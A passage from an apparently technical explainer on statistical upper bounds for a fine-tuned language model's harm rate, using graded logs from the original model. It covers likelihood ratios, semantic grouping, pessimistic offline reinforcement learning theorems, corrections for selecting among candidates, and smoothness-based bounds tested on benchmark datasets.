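The table extends the example of 500 tokens whose probabilities B raises or lowers by a fixed percentage. In the lower two rows, 100,000 replies are too few to contain the heaviest weights. Dividing by the second moment would therefore understate the effective sample size, so these rows show typical results of the full formula instead. The last column combines the coverage profile with A's 0.003%, using the value of N that gives the lowest bound.

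| Change in each token's probability | Largest ratio | Second moment | Effective sample size of 100,000 replies | Upper bound on B's harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5% | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 3.5 | about 28,700 | about 0.3% |
| ±10% | 5 × 10²⁰ | 145 | roughly 1,000 | about 5% |
| ±20% | 4 × 10³⁹ | 3.3 × 10⁸ | roughly 10 | about 75% |

In the first row, the largest ratio gives a vacuous bound, while the coverage profile gives one that meets a 1% tolerance. Doubling the token changes is enough to make the coverage profile's bound miss that tolerance. Actual fine-tuning doesn't change every token equally, so the table shows how sensitive the measures are but doesn't predict the bound for any particular model.

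The coverage profile also holds more information than the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which developers often monitor during fine-tuning. The KL divergence from A to B is the average of log w over B's replies, and the coverage profile describes the whole distribution of log w. Chen and colleagues prove that the profile is at most the KL divergence divided by log(N/e), for N of at least e. In the first row of the table, the KL divergence is about 0.63, so this bound allows up to 17% of B's replies to have a ratio of 100 or more, but the true share is about 0.02%. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence grew with sequence length but the coverage profile did not.

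Chen and colleagues caution that in general nobody can estimate the profile, because the probabilities behind a body of training text are unknown. A developer comparing two language models usually has these probabilities, and can estimate the profile in the same way as the unsupported mass, by sampling replies from B and counting how many reach the ratio N. The estimate depends on the probabilities being correct, and the 26% that Landesberg and Narayan found for an unchanged copy is a reason to test the software on two identical models first.

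### Grouping replies by meaning

All these ratios treat a reply as a string of tokens. If the model fine-tuned on a shop's returns policy ends every answer with the shop's slogan, that harmless slogan alone can produce a very large ratio. It seems more natural to say that A's log covers a reply if the log contains replies with much the same meaning.

To do this, the developer can sort replies into groups. People can sort them by subject or category of harm, or an algorithm can sort them by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that related texts usually get similar lists. The developer can also skip the groups and count a reply as covered if its embedding is close enough to that of a logged reply. The unsupported mass is then the share of B's replies that fall into groups with no logged replies or, if there are no groups, the share whose embeddings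 are too far from those of all logged replies.

Suppose 0.5% of A's replies are about returns, compared with 90% of B's, and 0.2% of B's replies belong to no logged group. B gives replies about returns 180 times as often as A, and gives replies in each other logged group no more often than A does. If replies in the same group are equally harmful on average whichever model gives them, the bound is 180 × 0.003% + 0.2%, or 0.74%, compared with 90.003% under a narrow definition of support.

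Nearly all of that improvement comes from the assumption of equal harm. If B's harm rate within the groups can exceed A's by δ, the bound rises by up to δ. With a tolerance of 1%, δ can be at most 0.26 percentage points here. Smaller groups make the assumption more believable but contain less evidence. If the developer split the log's roughly 500 replies on returns into 50 groups of ten, ten clean replies would bound the harm rate in each group only at 26%, and B's replies might fall into some of those groups much more often than A's do.

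Grouping replies by harm category can also be misleading. A category such as "weapons" contains both refusals and instructions, so a thousand refusals from A would appear to cover B's instructions. Splitting each category into harmful and harmless replies would make the assumption true automatically, but the developer would then have to grade every new reply before sorting it.

Embeddings have a related weakness. Suppose a drug's maximum dose is 20 mg a day. A tells patients to take 10 mg, and B gives the same answer except that the dose is 100 mg. Only B's reply is dangerous, but studies of other documents suggest that an embedding would barely separate the two. *RAGShield* (2026) reports 174 edits to numbers in passages written like government documents. The original and edited text had an average cosine similarity of about 0.999 with one embedding model and 0.998 with another, where 1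 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Changing an amount by $50,000 moved the embedding no more than changing it by $1.

A missing word can cause the same problem. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), a study of medical reports, "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" had similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 with three embedding models. "Arm" and "Upper extremity" mean nearly the same thing but scored lower with all three, at 0.41, 0.58 and 0.90.

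Some of this comes from how people choose the examples. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes one word, while rephrasing it changes many, so a simple comparison confuses the effect of meaning with the effect of how many words changed. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) separates the two effects and reports that reversing the meaning moved the embedding more than rewording did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings are therefore sensitive to negation. But a harm bound needs every dangerous change to move a reply out of its group, and the other seven comparisons show that embeddings don't guarantee this.

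In the dose example, the embedding puts B's reply in a group full of clean replies. If B makes this mistake in 1% of its answers, its true harm rate is at least 1%, while the bound could be close to 0.003%. Grouping by meaning can therefore make the bound too low, which is worse for a safety decision than the needlessly high bound that exact matching gives. Likelihood ratios would detect the changed dose. If A writes "100" at that point 0.1% of the time and B does so 90% of the time, that token alone has a ratio of 900. A developer could use both measures, and count a reply with a high ratio as covered only if people have checked that kind of difference, as with the slogan. The developer could always require a low ratio or a new grade when the difference involves a number, a negation or the name of a substance.

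*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses a weaker version of the assumption. It reweights an older model's graded replies so that their embeddings resemble those of a newer model's replies, then uses the weighted grades to correct an automatic grader. The proof requires the older model's embeddings to cover the region where the newer model's lie, and the grader's error to change gradually across that region. Because the second condition concerns the grader's error rather than harm itself, it can hold even when one reply is harmless and the other is not, as long as the grader detects that 100 mg is too much. It fails if the grader does not detect this.

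Their estimate is guaranteed to approach the true value as the samples grow, but it is not an upper bound for a sample of a given size. It can also converge slowly. One part of the error shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of graded replies and d is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. If d is 10, halving that part takes about 1,000 times as many graded replies.

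### Prompts, conversations and tool states

Even perfect coverage of replies provides little evidence about harm on prompts that are missing from the log. Suppose the developer logs only English prompts to A, then offers A in Portuguese without fine-tuning it. The logged and deployed models are the same, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the unsupported mass is 0%, but the log contains no evidence about harm in Portuguese. If 5% of the new prompts are in Portuguese, a worst-case bound has to add 5 percentage points for them.

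Correcting for new prompts would require a second ratio, the probability of a prompt in deployment divided by its probability in the log. The developer can compute the probability of a reply from the language model, but nobody has such a figure for users' prompts. The developer therefore has to estimate the ratio from samples of both sets of prompts, or group the prompts by meaning and accept the same risks as with replies.

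In a conversation, B's replies change what it has to answer next. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by calling software tools, also changes files, accounts and web pages. Suppose a task has 20 steps and at each one B has a 2% chance of making a tool call that A would never make. About 33% of B's runs then leave the log's support. After that, B may face a state that A never reached, and A's log has no record of what happens there, even if B goes back to acting exactly like A. Using the 2% measured on single steps as the unsupported mass would make the bound far too low for complete tasks.

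If users and tools react in the same way to the same history, their probabilities cancel, and the likelihood ratio of a run is the product of the ratios of the model's replies. If the users or software change, their probabilities may no longer cancel. Even when they do, changes of 5% per token raise the second moment of the ratio from 3.5 for one 500-token reply to about 7 × 10¹⁰ for a run of twenty such replies.

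Reweighting a log to evaluate a different policy can leave little usable data. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used the treatment records of 500 patients to evaluate other ways of choosing treatments. For a language model without their added selection method, the effective sample size was 2.1, and one patient's record had 317 times the average weight. Both figures were calculated after capping the ratio at each step at 20, which affected 89% of the ratios.

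*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the ratios by training a simulator on logged runs and letting the new agent act in it. Gaps in the log's coverage can still make the result wrong, because the simulator may be wrong about states that the logged agents never reached.

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* compares such approaches across the sciences and finds that each family of methods deals with only one or two kinds of poor coverage. It warns against treating missing support as thin overlap, since capping the weights can steady an estimate but can't supply missing outcomes. It also notes that researchers have no common standard for reporting coverage. For single decisions, Khan and colleagues have shown how to narrow the worst-case range by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. Extending this to whole sequences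 with missing steps is still an open problem, as is working out what a log can establish about one turn of a conversation when nobody knows how the user would have responded. Until someone solves these problems, a developer who wants a guarantee for the 20-step task has to count as harmful every run that leaves the log, which puts the bound at 33% or more.

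## What the theorems of pessimistic offline reinforcement learning guarantee

A worst-case bound of 33% or 90% is too high to support releasing a model. Yet theorists have proved that pessimism is close to the best possible rule in some offline reinforcement learning problems, even when the log covers few of the candidate policies. The two results are compatible because the theorems limit how much worse the chosen policy can be than the best one, and that limit can hold even if the bounds on most other policies are far from the true values.

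### Choosing by the lower confidence bound

Suppose a chatbot can answer medical questions in three styles, and graders have checked some logged answers in each.

| Style | Harmless answers in the log | Point estimate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 880 of 1,000 | 88% | about 86% |
| Detailed | 45 of 50 | 90% | about 80% |
| Step-by-step | 3 of 3 | 100% | about 37% |

A developer who trusts the point estimates picks the step-by-step style, whose estimate is based on three answers. A pessimistic developer picks the short style because it has the highest lower bound.

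The guarantee for the pessimistic choice has a short proof. Write V for an option's true value and L for its lower bound, and suppose that all the lower bounds hold. Then V(chosen) ≥ L(chosen) ≥ L(other), so

V(other) − V(chosen) ≤ V(other) − L(other).

The loss relative to any other option is at most the gap between that option's true value and its lower bound. If 90% of detailed answers are really harmless, the developer loses at most 10 percentage points by not using them. This limit would stay the same even if the bound for the step-by-step style fell from 37% to 0%.

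The more options there are, the more likely one with few records will look best by luck. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an extreme example with 1,000 options. The best option succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 records. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time and have one record each. At least one of them almost certainly succeeded on its only trial, which gives it an observed success rate of 100%, while the best option's observed rate is almost certainly lower. Choosing the option with the highest observed rate therefore nearly always selects one that fails 99% of the time.

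Buckman and colleagues prove that one large overestimate for any policy can ruin the choice of policy, while underestimates do little damage as long as the estimate for at least one good policy is not much too low. Their bound on the loss adds (1 + α) times the uncertainty about one good policy to (1 − α) times the largest uncertainty about any policy, where α runs from 0 for no pessimism to 1 for full pessimism. If these uncertainties are 2 and 90 percentage points and the good policy is the best one, the bound is 92 points without pessimism and 4 with full pessimism.

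The paper's experiments on a small grid world and four simple video games broadly matched this analysis. In one game, Freeway, the pessimistic method barely improved on copying the logged behaviour, although a method without pessimism did nearly as well as possible on some datasets.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Many tasks take several steps, and each action affects the situations that follow. Pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm that Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) introduced in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it does the following:

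1. It uses the log to estimate the value of each action in each situation, which is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next situation.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) that is at least as large as the likely error in the estimate for action a in situation s.
3. It raises any negative result to zero and lowers any result above the largest reward still obtainable to that maximum.
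4. It picks the action with the highest remaining value and passes that value back to the step before.

In the simplest problems, which have a limited number of situations and actions, the penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. In a given situation, an action with 10,000 records has about a tenth of the penalty of an action with 100.

If the penalties cover the estimation errors everywhere, the algorithm's loss against the best policy over T steps satisfies

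loss ≤ 2 · (E[Γ₁(s₁, a₁)] + … + E[Γ_T(s_T, a_T)]),

with the situations and actions taken from the best policy's own path. The factor of 2 appears because an estimate may already be too low by as much as Γ before the algorithm subtracts Γ again. Jin and colleagues state the theorem for the best policy, but the same proof works for any other comparison policy.

Suppose an agent's task has 20 steps and each harmless step earns a reward of 1. If the penalty is 0.01 at every step of the best policy's path, the chosen policy takes on average at most 0.4 more harmful steps per run than the best policy. This bound holds however large the penalties are elsewhere. But if the best policy relies on an action missing from the log, the penalty for that action can be as large as the whole remaining reward, and the theorem guarantees little or nothing.

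Even when the log covers a path well, a useful guarantee may require a great deal of data. When rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a constant times d^(3/2) · T²/√K, up to a logarithmic factor, where T is the number of steps per run and K is the number of logged runs. With 10 features, 20 steps, and both the constant and the logarithmic factor set to 1, K has to exceed 400,000 before this bound falls below 20, the most that any policy could lose. The formula shows how the bound shrinks as data accumulate, but it was not designed to give a tight figure for a particular log.

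They also prove that, for any algorithm, there is one of these linear problems in which its expected loss is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Pessimistic value iteration is close to optimal in the sense that it matches this lower limit up to a logarithmic factor and factors that depend on the number of features and the number of steps.

### Choosing a model and reporting its harm rate

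Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting the same large constant from every policy's estimated value achieves nothing, because the policies' ranking stays the same. In a harm report, adding 5 percentage points to every model's upper bound also leaves the choice of model unchanged, but it makes every published figure 5 points worse.

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned A into three candidates and computed a worst-case bound for each.

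| Candidate | Upper bound on harm rate | True harm rate, unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| B2 | 5.1% | 0.05% |
| B3 | 100% | 2% |

A pessimistic developer selects B1. B2 is slightly safer, but choosing B1 instead loses only 0.05 percentage points, and the bound on B1 guarantees that the loss relative to any candidate is at most 0.15 points. The choice is sound despite the vacuous bound on B3.

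Now suppose the developer needs B2, perhaps because only B2 works in the customers' language, and the release limit is 0.2%. B2's true harm rate is 0.05%, but its bound is about 5%. A model that does harm in 5% of its replies could have received the same bound. The developer has no alternative that the logged data covers better, and B2's bound is too loose to show that B2 meets the limit.

The theorems also bound how much worse the chosen policy can be than the best candidate, whereas a release limit applies to the chosen policy's own harm rate. A policy whose harm rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the best candidate's is still dangerous if the best candidate does harm in 10% of its replies.

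Selecting by the worst-case bound also favours candidates that resemble A, so a model that has learned to tell harmless jokes can rank below one that has learned nothing. Buckman and colleagues analyse similar methods that penalise any departure from the logged behaviour. They show that such a penalty amounts to assuming the greatest possible uncertainty about every departure, and that these methods are not guaranteed to find the best policy even with unlimited data. They recommend penalties based on measured uncertainty instead, but wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet compute them properly for neural networks.

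### Why choosing among many models weakens a bound

A 95% bound on the harm rate of one model chosen in advance is wrong at most 5% of the time. Suppose a developer tests a model with a true harm rate of 1% on 300 fresh replies. The chance that all 300 are harmless is 4.9%, and in that case the rule of three wrongly gives a bound just below 1%. If the developer tests twenty such models separately, there is a 63% chance that at least one produces no harmful replies. A developer who then reports that model's bound will be wrong, even though each bound was calculated correctly.

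The simplest fix is a union bound, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the twenty models. Each then gets 0.25%, and the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 6, so a clean record of 300 replies gives a bound of 2% instead of 1%. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of models, reaching 3.3% when choosing among 1,000 and 5.6% when choosing among a million.

Selecting a model first and testing it afterwards often takes fewer grades than applying a union bound to all the candidates. Jiang and Xie describe the usual machine-learning practice of evaluating the selected candidate on data not used to select it. The developer could grade 300 replies from each of the twenty models, pick one, and grade about 300 new replies from it. If the new replies are all harmless, the bound is 1% after about 6,300 grades, compared with about 12,000 for the union bound. The method allows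 only one such test, because if the selected model fails and the developer moves on to the next, the bound must again account for selection.

The worst-case bound from A's log partly avoids this problem. In the formula H(B) ≤ W · H(A) + P(w > W), the grades are used only to bound A's harm rate. That bound doesn't depend on B, so the 0.003% needs no correction however many versions the developer trains. The developer must still correct the estimates of P(w > W) for the number of versions, but these require only sampled replies and likelihood ratios. If 100,000 replies from each of twenty versions contain none with a ratio above W, the correction raises the bound on this term from 0.003% to 0.006%. Estimates that reweight individual grades must themselves be corrected for the number of versions, because a version's weights may produce a low estimate from the log by chance.

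Some learning methods search through infinitely many policies, so counting the candidates can't measure how complex the set is. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty that covers the error for all policies at once. The loss then depends on how well the log covers the best policy and on the complexity of the set of policies, measured by its Natarajan dimension. This is roughly the largest number of situations, each with two options, for which every combination of choices matches some policy in the set.

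Covering a whole set of policies can require a large allowance for error. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) gives formulas both for one fixed policy and for all policies in a set. For a log of 100,000 records in which the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 6 percentage points for one fixed policy. It is about 42 points for a set with a Natarajan dimension of 10, and it exceeds 100 points above a dimension of 60. These figures are much larger than 0.003% partly because the formulas cover any distribution of outcomes and do not make use of the absence of harm in a log. They still show that a guarantee can quickly become vacuous as the set of policies becomes more flexible.

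PAC-Bayes bounds can be tighter when the developer has a good idea in advance of which models are likely to be chosen. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error unequally among the models. If the developer assigns half of it to one favourite before testing and splits the rest equally among the other nineteen, 300 clean replies bound the harm rate at 1.2% for the favourite and 2.2% for any other model.

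The general version handles infinitely many models. Before seeing any grades, the developer fixes a probability distribution P over models, and afterwards may pick any other distribution Q. If every model in Q has a clean record on the same n tests, then with 95% confidence their average harm rate is at most about

(KL(Q ∥ P) + ln(2√n/0.05))/n.

The KL divergence here compares distributions over models, not over replies. With 100,000 tests, the bound is about 0.009% if Q equals P, 0.11% if the divergence is 100, and 1% if it is 1,000. The guarantee applies only to the average over Q, or to a model drawn from Q at random. A guarantee for one exact setting of a network's weights needs an additional argument, because the divergence of that setting from a smooth P is infinite.

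### When pessimism rejects every candidate

Pessimism can fail even at choosing between options. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies systems that sample several replies to a prompt from an unchanged language model and pick one. Each reply is either good or bad, and the system has to learn to tell which from graded examples.

In the counterexample, every prompt has the same two possible replies, one short and one long. On all prompts except one, the short reply is good and the long reply may be good or bad. On the exceptional prompt, the long reply is good and the short reply may be good or bad. Nobody knows in advance which prompt is the exception, so it could be any prompt that was not among the examples. Either reply to such a prompt might therefore be bad, so a pessimistic rule scores both 0 and cannot choose between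 them.

But the pessimistic rule assumes the worst about each reply separately, even though the two replies cannot both be bad. Picking the short reply for every new prompt would go wrong on at most one prompt.

Hanneke and colleagues' method instead learns to compare two replies. It compares every pair of candidates and returns the reply with the most wins. If every good reply beats every bad one, the returned reply is good whenever at least one candidate is. They prove that, given enough examples and candidates, this works for every class of reward functions that any method can learn in their setting.

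The counterexample is a mathematical construction, so it does not show how often pessimism fails in practice. In another of their examples, the replies have a known order and are good up to an unknown cut-off. Pessimism succeeds here by accepting the earliest candidate, but learning a good-or-bad score for each reply from the training examples alone fails.

A developer faces a similar deadlock if three new models all have harm bounds of 100%. Comparing the models could break the tie, but it would not show that the winner meets a release limit. Hanneke and colleagues assume that the original model gives a good reply to each prompt with at least some fixed probability, so a large enough set of candidate replies very probably contains a good one. The developer can't similarly assume that one of the three models is safe enough, because that is what the developer is trying to find out.

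According to Wan and colleagues, the method of Jin, Ren and colleagues gives an infinite penalty to any policy without overlap, meaning one that sometimes takes an action the old policy could not have taken. The method therefore cannot rank policies when all of them have such gaps. Wan and colleagues instead add to the penalty only the share of logged situations where a gap occurs, so a policy with gaps in 2% of situations ranks above one with gaps in 60%, other things being equal. This share plays the same role as the unsupported mass in a harm bound.

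### Bounds for rare, severe harm

A harm rate counts a mildly rude reply and a recipe for poison equally if both cross the threshold. Wan and colleagues instead bound the whole distribution of outcomes. If graders score the severity of each reply from 0 to 100, the method estimates the share of replies at or below every score, with one margin of error that holds for all scores at once. A developer can then choose the threshold for "harmful" after seeing the results without correcting for that choice.

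The same allowance also bounds other measures of risk, such as conditional value-at-risk, the average severity of the worst replies (for example, the worst 1%). Its error is at most the allowance multiplied by D/(1 − α), where D is the highest possible severity score and 1 − α is the share of replies counted as the worst. The table shows the effect of an allowance of 0.1 percentage points on a severity scale from 0 to 100.

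| Measure | Multiplier | Possible error in severity points |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all replies | 100 | 0.1 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 |

The bound becomes vacuous for the worst 0.1%, because an error of 100 points covers the whole scale. Reaching an allowance of 0.1 points would take about 365 million records in the earlier example with two equally likely actions. Wan and colleagues conclude that learning for such measures is statistically no harder than learning for the average. This is true of how fast the error falls as the log grows, but the multiplier still makes the bound much looser for rarer harm.

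Missing support has an even stronger effect on the average severity of the worst replies. If 0.1% of B's replies are unsupported, the worst case adds only 0.1 points to the average severity of all replies, but up to 10 points to the average of the worst 1%. If 1% are unsupported, they could make up the entire worst 1% and all have a severity of 100. The upper bound on that average is then 100, even if every logged reply is harmless.

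Wan and colleagues also describe a version that fills the gaps with a model's predicted outcomes. In their formula, the error of those predictions replaces the unsupported share, so accurate predictions could tighten the bound considerably. But that error can't be measured from the log, because the log contains no outcomes from the gaps.

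## Tests on datasets where the true answer is known

A log lacks the outcomes needed to check predictions about unlogged behaviour, so researchers test on datasets where those outcomes are known. They hide some of the outcomes, compute a bound or train a policy on the rest, and compare the result with the truth. The main tests of this kind use news articles, a yeast dataset, photographs and credit-card records, and none involves text from a language model.

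### Limiting how quickly harm can change

The worst-case bound counts an unsupported action as certain to do harm, even in a situation almost identical to one where the same action was safe. Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that an action has similar average outcomes in similar situations. Let m(x) be the average harm when a system takes a particular action in situation x, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between two situations. The assumption is

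|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

Mathematicians call such a function L-Lipschitz, where L is the steepest slope it may have. The assumption is about averages because two nearly identical people can react differently by chance.

Suppose a fitness app has never recommended a certain exercise to users like Maria. The exercise injured 2% of users at a distance of 0.3 from her and 6% of users at a distance of 0.1. If L is 0.5, the injury rate among the more distant users implies that Maria's risk is at most 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 17%. The rate among the closer users implies that it is at most 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 11%. Both bounds hold, so her risk is at most 11%, whereas the worst-case rule would have set the bound at 100%.

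In general, the ceiling for an unsupported action in situation x is

U(x) = min(1, the smallest value of m(xⱼ) + L · d(x, xⱼ)),

where xⱼ runs over the logged situations in which the old policy could have taken that action. A model fitted to the log supplies the values of m(xⱼ). The new policy's harm rate is then at most the supported harm R plus the average of U(x) over its unsupported actions, weighted by how often it takes them. Khan and colleagues write out the lower bound, which subtracts the distance term and takes the largest result, and the same argument gives this upper version. With no limit on L, every ceiling is 1 and the formula becomes the worst-case bound R + u.

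The ceilings are easy to compute because unsupported situations never lower each other's ceilings. A route from a logged situation to an unsupported situation x through another unsupported one is at least as long as the direct route, so it can't give a lower ceiling. Khan and colleagues also prove that the bound is sharp under this assumption.

### Hidden clicks on a news page

In May 2009, Yahoo's front page showed visitors articles picked at random from a pool that editors had chosen. Any article could appear to any visitor, so the records give a direct estimate of the click rate under other ways of choosing articles. Khan and colleagues used one hour of this data, with 16,628 visits. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe each visitor.

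They then pretended that Yahoo had used a more selective policy, under which visitors scoring at most 0.5 on one of the five numbers, a predictor of clicking, would see only the more promising half of the articles. This left 10,086 visits as the log. The policies to be evaluated lower the cut-off from 0.5 to T, so visitors scoring between T and 0.5 see the full pool again. The log contains no visits in which these visitors saw the less promising articles.

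The table gives the results for L = 1. The last column is calculated from the other two, using the fact that the assumption-free interval cannot be wider than the share of visits with missing overlap.

| Cut-off T | Visits with missing overlap | Reduction in width against the assumption-free interval | Remaining width, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% | 4.5 points |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% | 2.3 points |
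| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% | 1.1 points |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% | 0.4 points |

L = 1 is a weak assumption here, because it allows the click rate to go from 0% to 100% between two visitors who differ by the full range of one number. The intervals still shrink a great deal because the gap is narrow. On the number that creates the gap, an affected visitor is at most 0.1 away from the supported region with a cut-off of 0.4, and at most 0.25 away with a cut-off of 0.25.

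Most of the reduction must come from the upper end, which is the end used to bound harm. Clicks are rare (Khan and colleagues use a click rate of 4.5% as an example target), so assuming that nobody in the gap clicks is nearly right, while assuming that everyone does gives a rate that is far too high. Harmful replies are also rare, so smoothness could tighten a harm bound in the same way.

The test also shows that predictions alone can be unreliable. A model fitted to the log overestimated the new policies' click rates, and its error grew as the cut-off fell and the gap widened. The smoothness intervals widened along with the error. For larger values of L, they consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the randomly chosen articles, although an interval can do so without containing the true value.

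Khan and colleagues advise against fixing L in advance. They suggest finding the largest L at which a policy still meets its target, then asking whether that value is plausible. With a cut-off of 0.3, the click rate is guaranteed to be at least 4.5% if L is at most 0.5. The same calculation for model B requires a much smaller L when the harm tolerance is low. If B's unsupported mass is 10% and each unsupported reply is at a distance of 0.2 from a logged reply with no harm, a tolerance of 1% requires L to be at most about 0.5. A tolerance of 0.01% requires L to be at most 0.0035, which means that two replies one unit apart could differ in harm rate by at most 0.35 percentage points.

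### When the assumed slope is too small

The yeast test measures how often the intervals contain the true value. Khan and colleagues kept the four most common classes of a standard classification dataset, which left 1,299 cases with eight numbers each. They treated these cases as the whole population, so they could calculate every policy's true value. An action is a guess at the class, and its outcome is 1 if the guess is right. The new policy draws guesses from the probabilities of a fitted model, and the old policy does the same after setting every probability below 5% to zero. At most three of the four classes can fall below 5%, so the new policy's unsupported mass is always under 15%.

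They drew 10,000 samples with replacement, built an interval from them, and repeated this 10,000 times. An interval counts as correct in the table if the true value lies inside it or within a small margin of either end.

| L | Intervals that could be computed | Correct within 1 point | Correct within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 96.9% | 76.6% |
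| 5 | 100% | 98.4% | 84.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.2% | 89.5% |

Most failures at L = 1 and L = 2 are cases where the method produces no interval. Suppose the fitted model predicts that a guess has a 20% chance of being right in one supported case and a 50% chance in another case 0.1 away. The slope between them is 3, so no function with L = 2 can pass through both points. The problem then has no solution, which Khan and colleagues count as a miss. Larger samples expose more of these conflicts. At L = 2, intervals were correct within one point 85.9% of the time with 5,000 samples, but only 9.5% of the time with 10,000.

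The steepest slope between supported points is therefore a lower limit for L. L may need to be higher, because outcomes may change faster inside the gap, where the log has no data. The lower limit also depends on the fitted model. Khan and colleagues recommend smooth models, since methods based on decision trees produce sudden jumps that require a larger L.

A clean log doesn't provide even a lower limit on L. All of A's 100,000 replies are graded 0, so the steepest slope of the fitted harm rate is 0. If the developer set L to 0, the calculation would finish without any conflict and give a bound close to 0.003%. In the yeast test, setting L too small caused a visible failure, but that can't happen with a clean log, even if safety training has taught A to stop just short of dangerous replies.

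The coverage figures are also not good enough for a release decision. The worst-case assumption holds by construction in this test, yet intervals based on it alone were correct within half a point only 89.5% of the time. They missed because they don't account for sampling error in the supported part. A margin of one percentage point is also 100 times as large as a harm tolerance of 0.01%.

Allowing for sampling error is harder with smoothness bounds than with worst-case bounds. Khan and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the best possible estimate of a smoothness bound shrinks roughly like n^(−2/(k+2)), where n is the sample size and k is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Halving the typical error takes about 128 times as much data with five dimensions and about 1,000 times as much with eight. For the worst-case bound, it takes four times as much. Susmann and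 colleagues get the same rate as the worst-case bound by slightly widening their bounds to smooth out abrupt cut-offs.

An earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues does allow for uncertainty in the fitted model. On a simplified version of the yeast data, its intervals were 43% to 58% wider than those of Khan and colleagues. Khan and colleagues consider the earlier method's intervals wider than necessary for evaluating a policy, but a developer who has to guarantee a limit on harm may still prefer them.

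*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) builds confidence intervals for treatment effects from a Lipschitz assumption, which limits how steeply a function can change. In its simulations, the intervals for the region without overlap contained the true effect every time, while a standard method missed it more often as overlap decreased. But the paper took the Lipschitz constant from the 95th percentile of slopes in the underlying effect, and a developer doesn't know the corresponding slopes for unlogged replies.

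### Three ways to learn from logs with gaps

While Khan and colleagues evaluate a given policy, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims study how to learn a new one in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, where some actions are unsupported, meaning the logging policy never takes them. They begin with ordinary importance weighting, which scores unsupported actions as 0. Suppose harmless replies earn 0 and harmful ones −1. One policy does harm 10% of the time, always through supported actions. Another does harm 70% of the time, 10% through supported actions and 60% through unsupported ones. Both appear to do harm 10% of the time, so a learner may pick the worse policy however much data it has. The resulting loss in reward can be as large as the range of rewards multiplied by the largest probability that any candidate policy gives to unsupported actions.

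The paper compares three remedies:

- Restricting actions means setting the new policy's probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescaling the rest. This removes the gap but may also remove the best action. The system must also consult the old policy each time it acts.
- Extrapolating rewards means filling the gaps with assumed values. These can be the worst possible reward or the predictions of a fitted model, in which case the bias equals the average prediction error on the unsupported actions.
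- Restricting policies means considering only candidates whose unsupported mass is at most a chosen limit κ. The learner can estimate this mass as 1 minus the average importance weight.

The guarantee for the third remedy's estimate depends on p, the smallest probability the old policy gives to any supported action. If p is 1%, the formula requires about 7.4 million records to estimate the unsupported mass to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. That number grows with 1/p², so the guarantee is useless for long texts, where p is almost zero. A developer who can sample from B avoids the problem by counting unsupported replies directly.

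Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on two datasets, CIFAR10 and a set of credit-card records. CIFAR10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and choosing the right class earns a reward of 1. Their old policy for CIFAR10, a partly trained neural network, was right 57.4% of the time. For the credit-card data, they used 20 of the 28 numbers in each record as the situation and the other eight as the rewards of eight actions. On both datasets, they set the old policy's action probabilities to zero where they were below 1%, and made the policy more decisive so that this removed more actions.

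Ordinary importance weighting got worse as more actions lost support. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is identical to assuming the worst reward, since both give unsupported actions a reward of 0. Shifting the same rewards to between −1 and 0 made it much worse, because 0 was then the best possible reward. Restricting actions also did poorly, and the paper suggests it often removed the best action.

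Policy restriction did well on both datasets, as did a doubly robust method, which combines a fitted model with importance weighting. When the researchers gave the fitted model fewer input features, the doubly robust method and the other methods that relied on the model did worse, but policy restriction was unaffected. The researchers recommend policy restriction for that reason.

With policy restriction on CIFAR10, accuracy fell modestly as more actions lacked support. The learned policy scored 88.4% when 43% of actions were unsupported. At 81% unsupported, it scored 84.7% when the researchers chose the strictness of the restriction with their own estimate, 83.5% when they used the worst-case estimate, and 85.2% when they used the true answers. Using the worst-case estimate therefore lowered the score by less than two percentage points compared with either alternative. The paper labels these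 figures error rates, but choosing with the true answers gave the highest values, so they must be accuracies.

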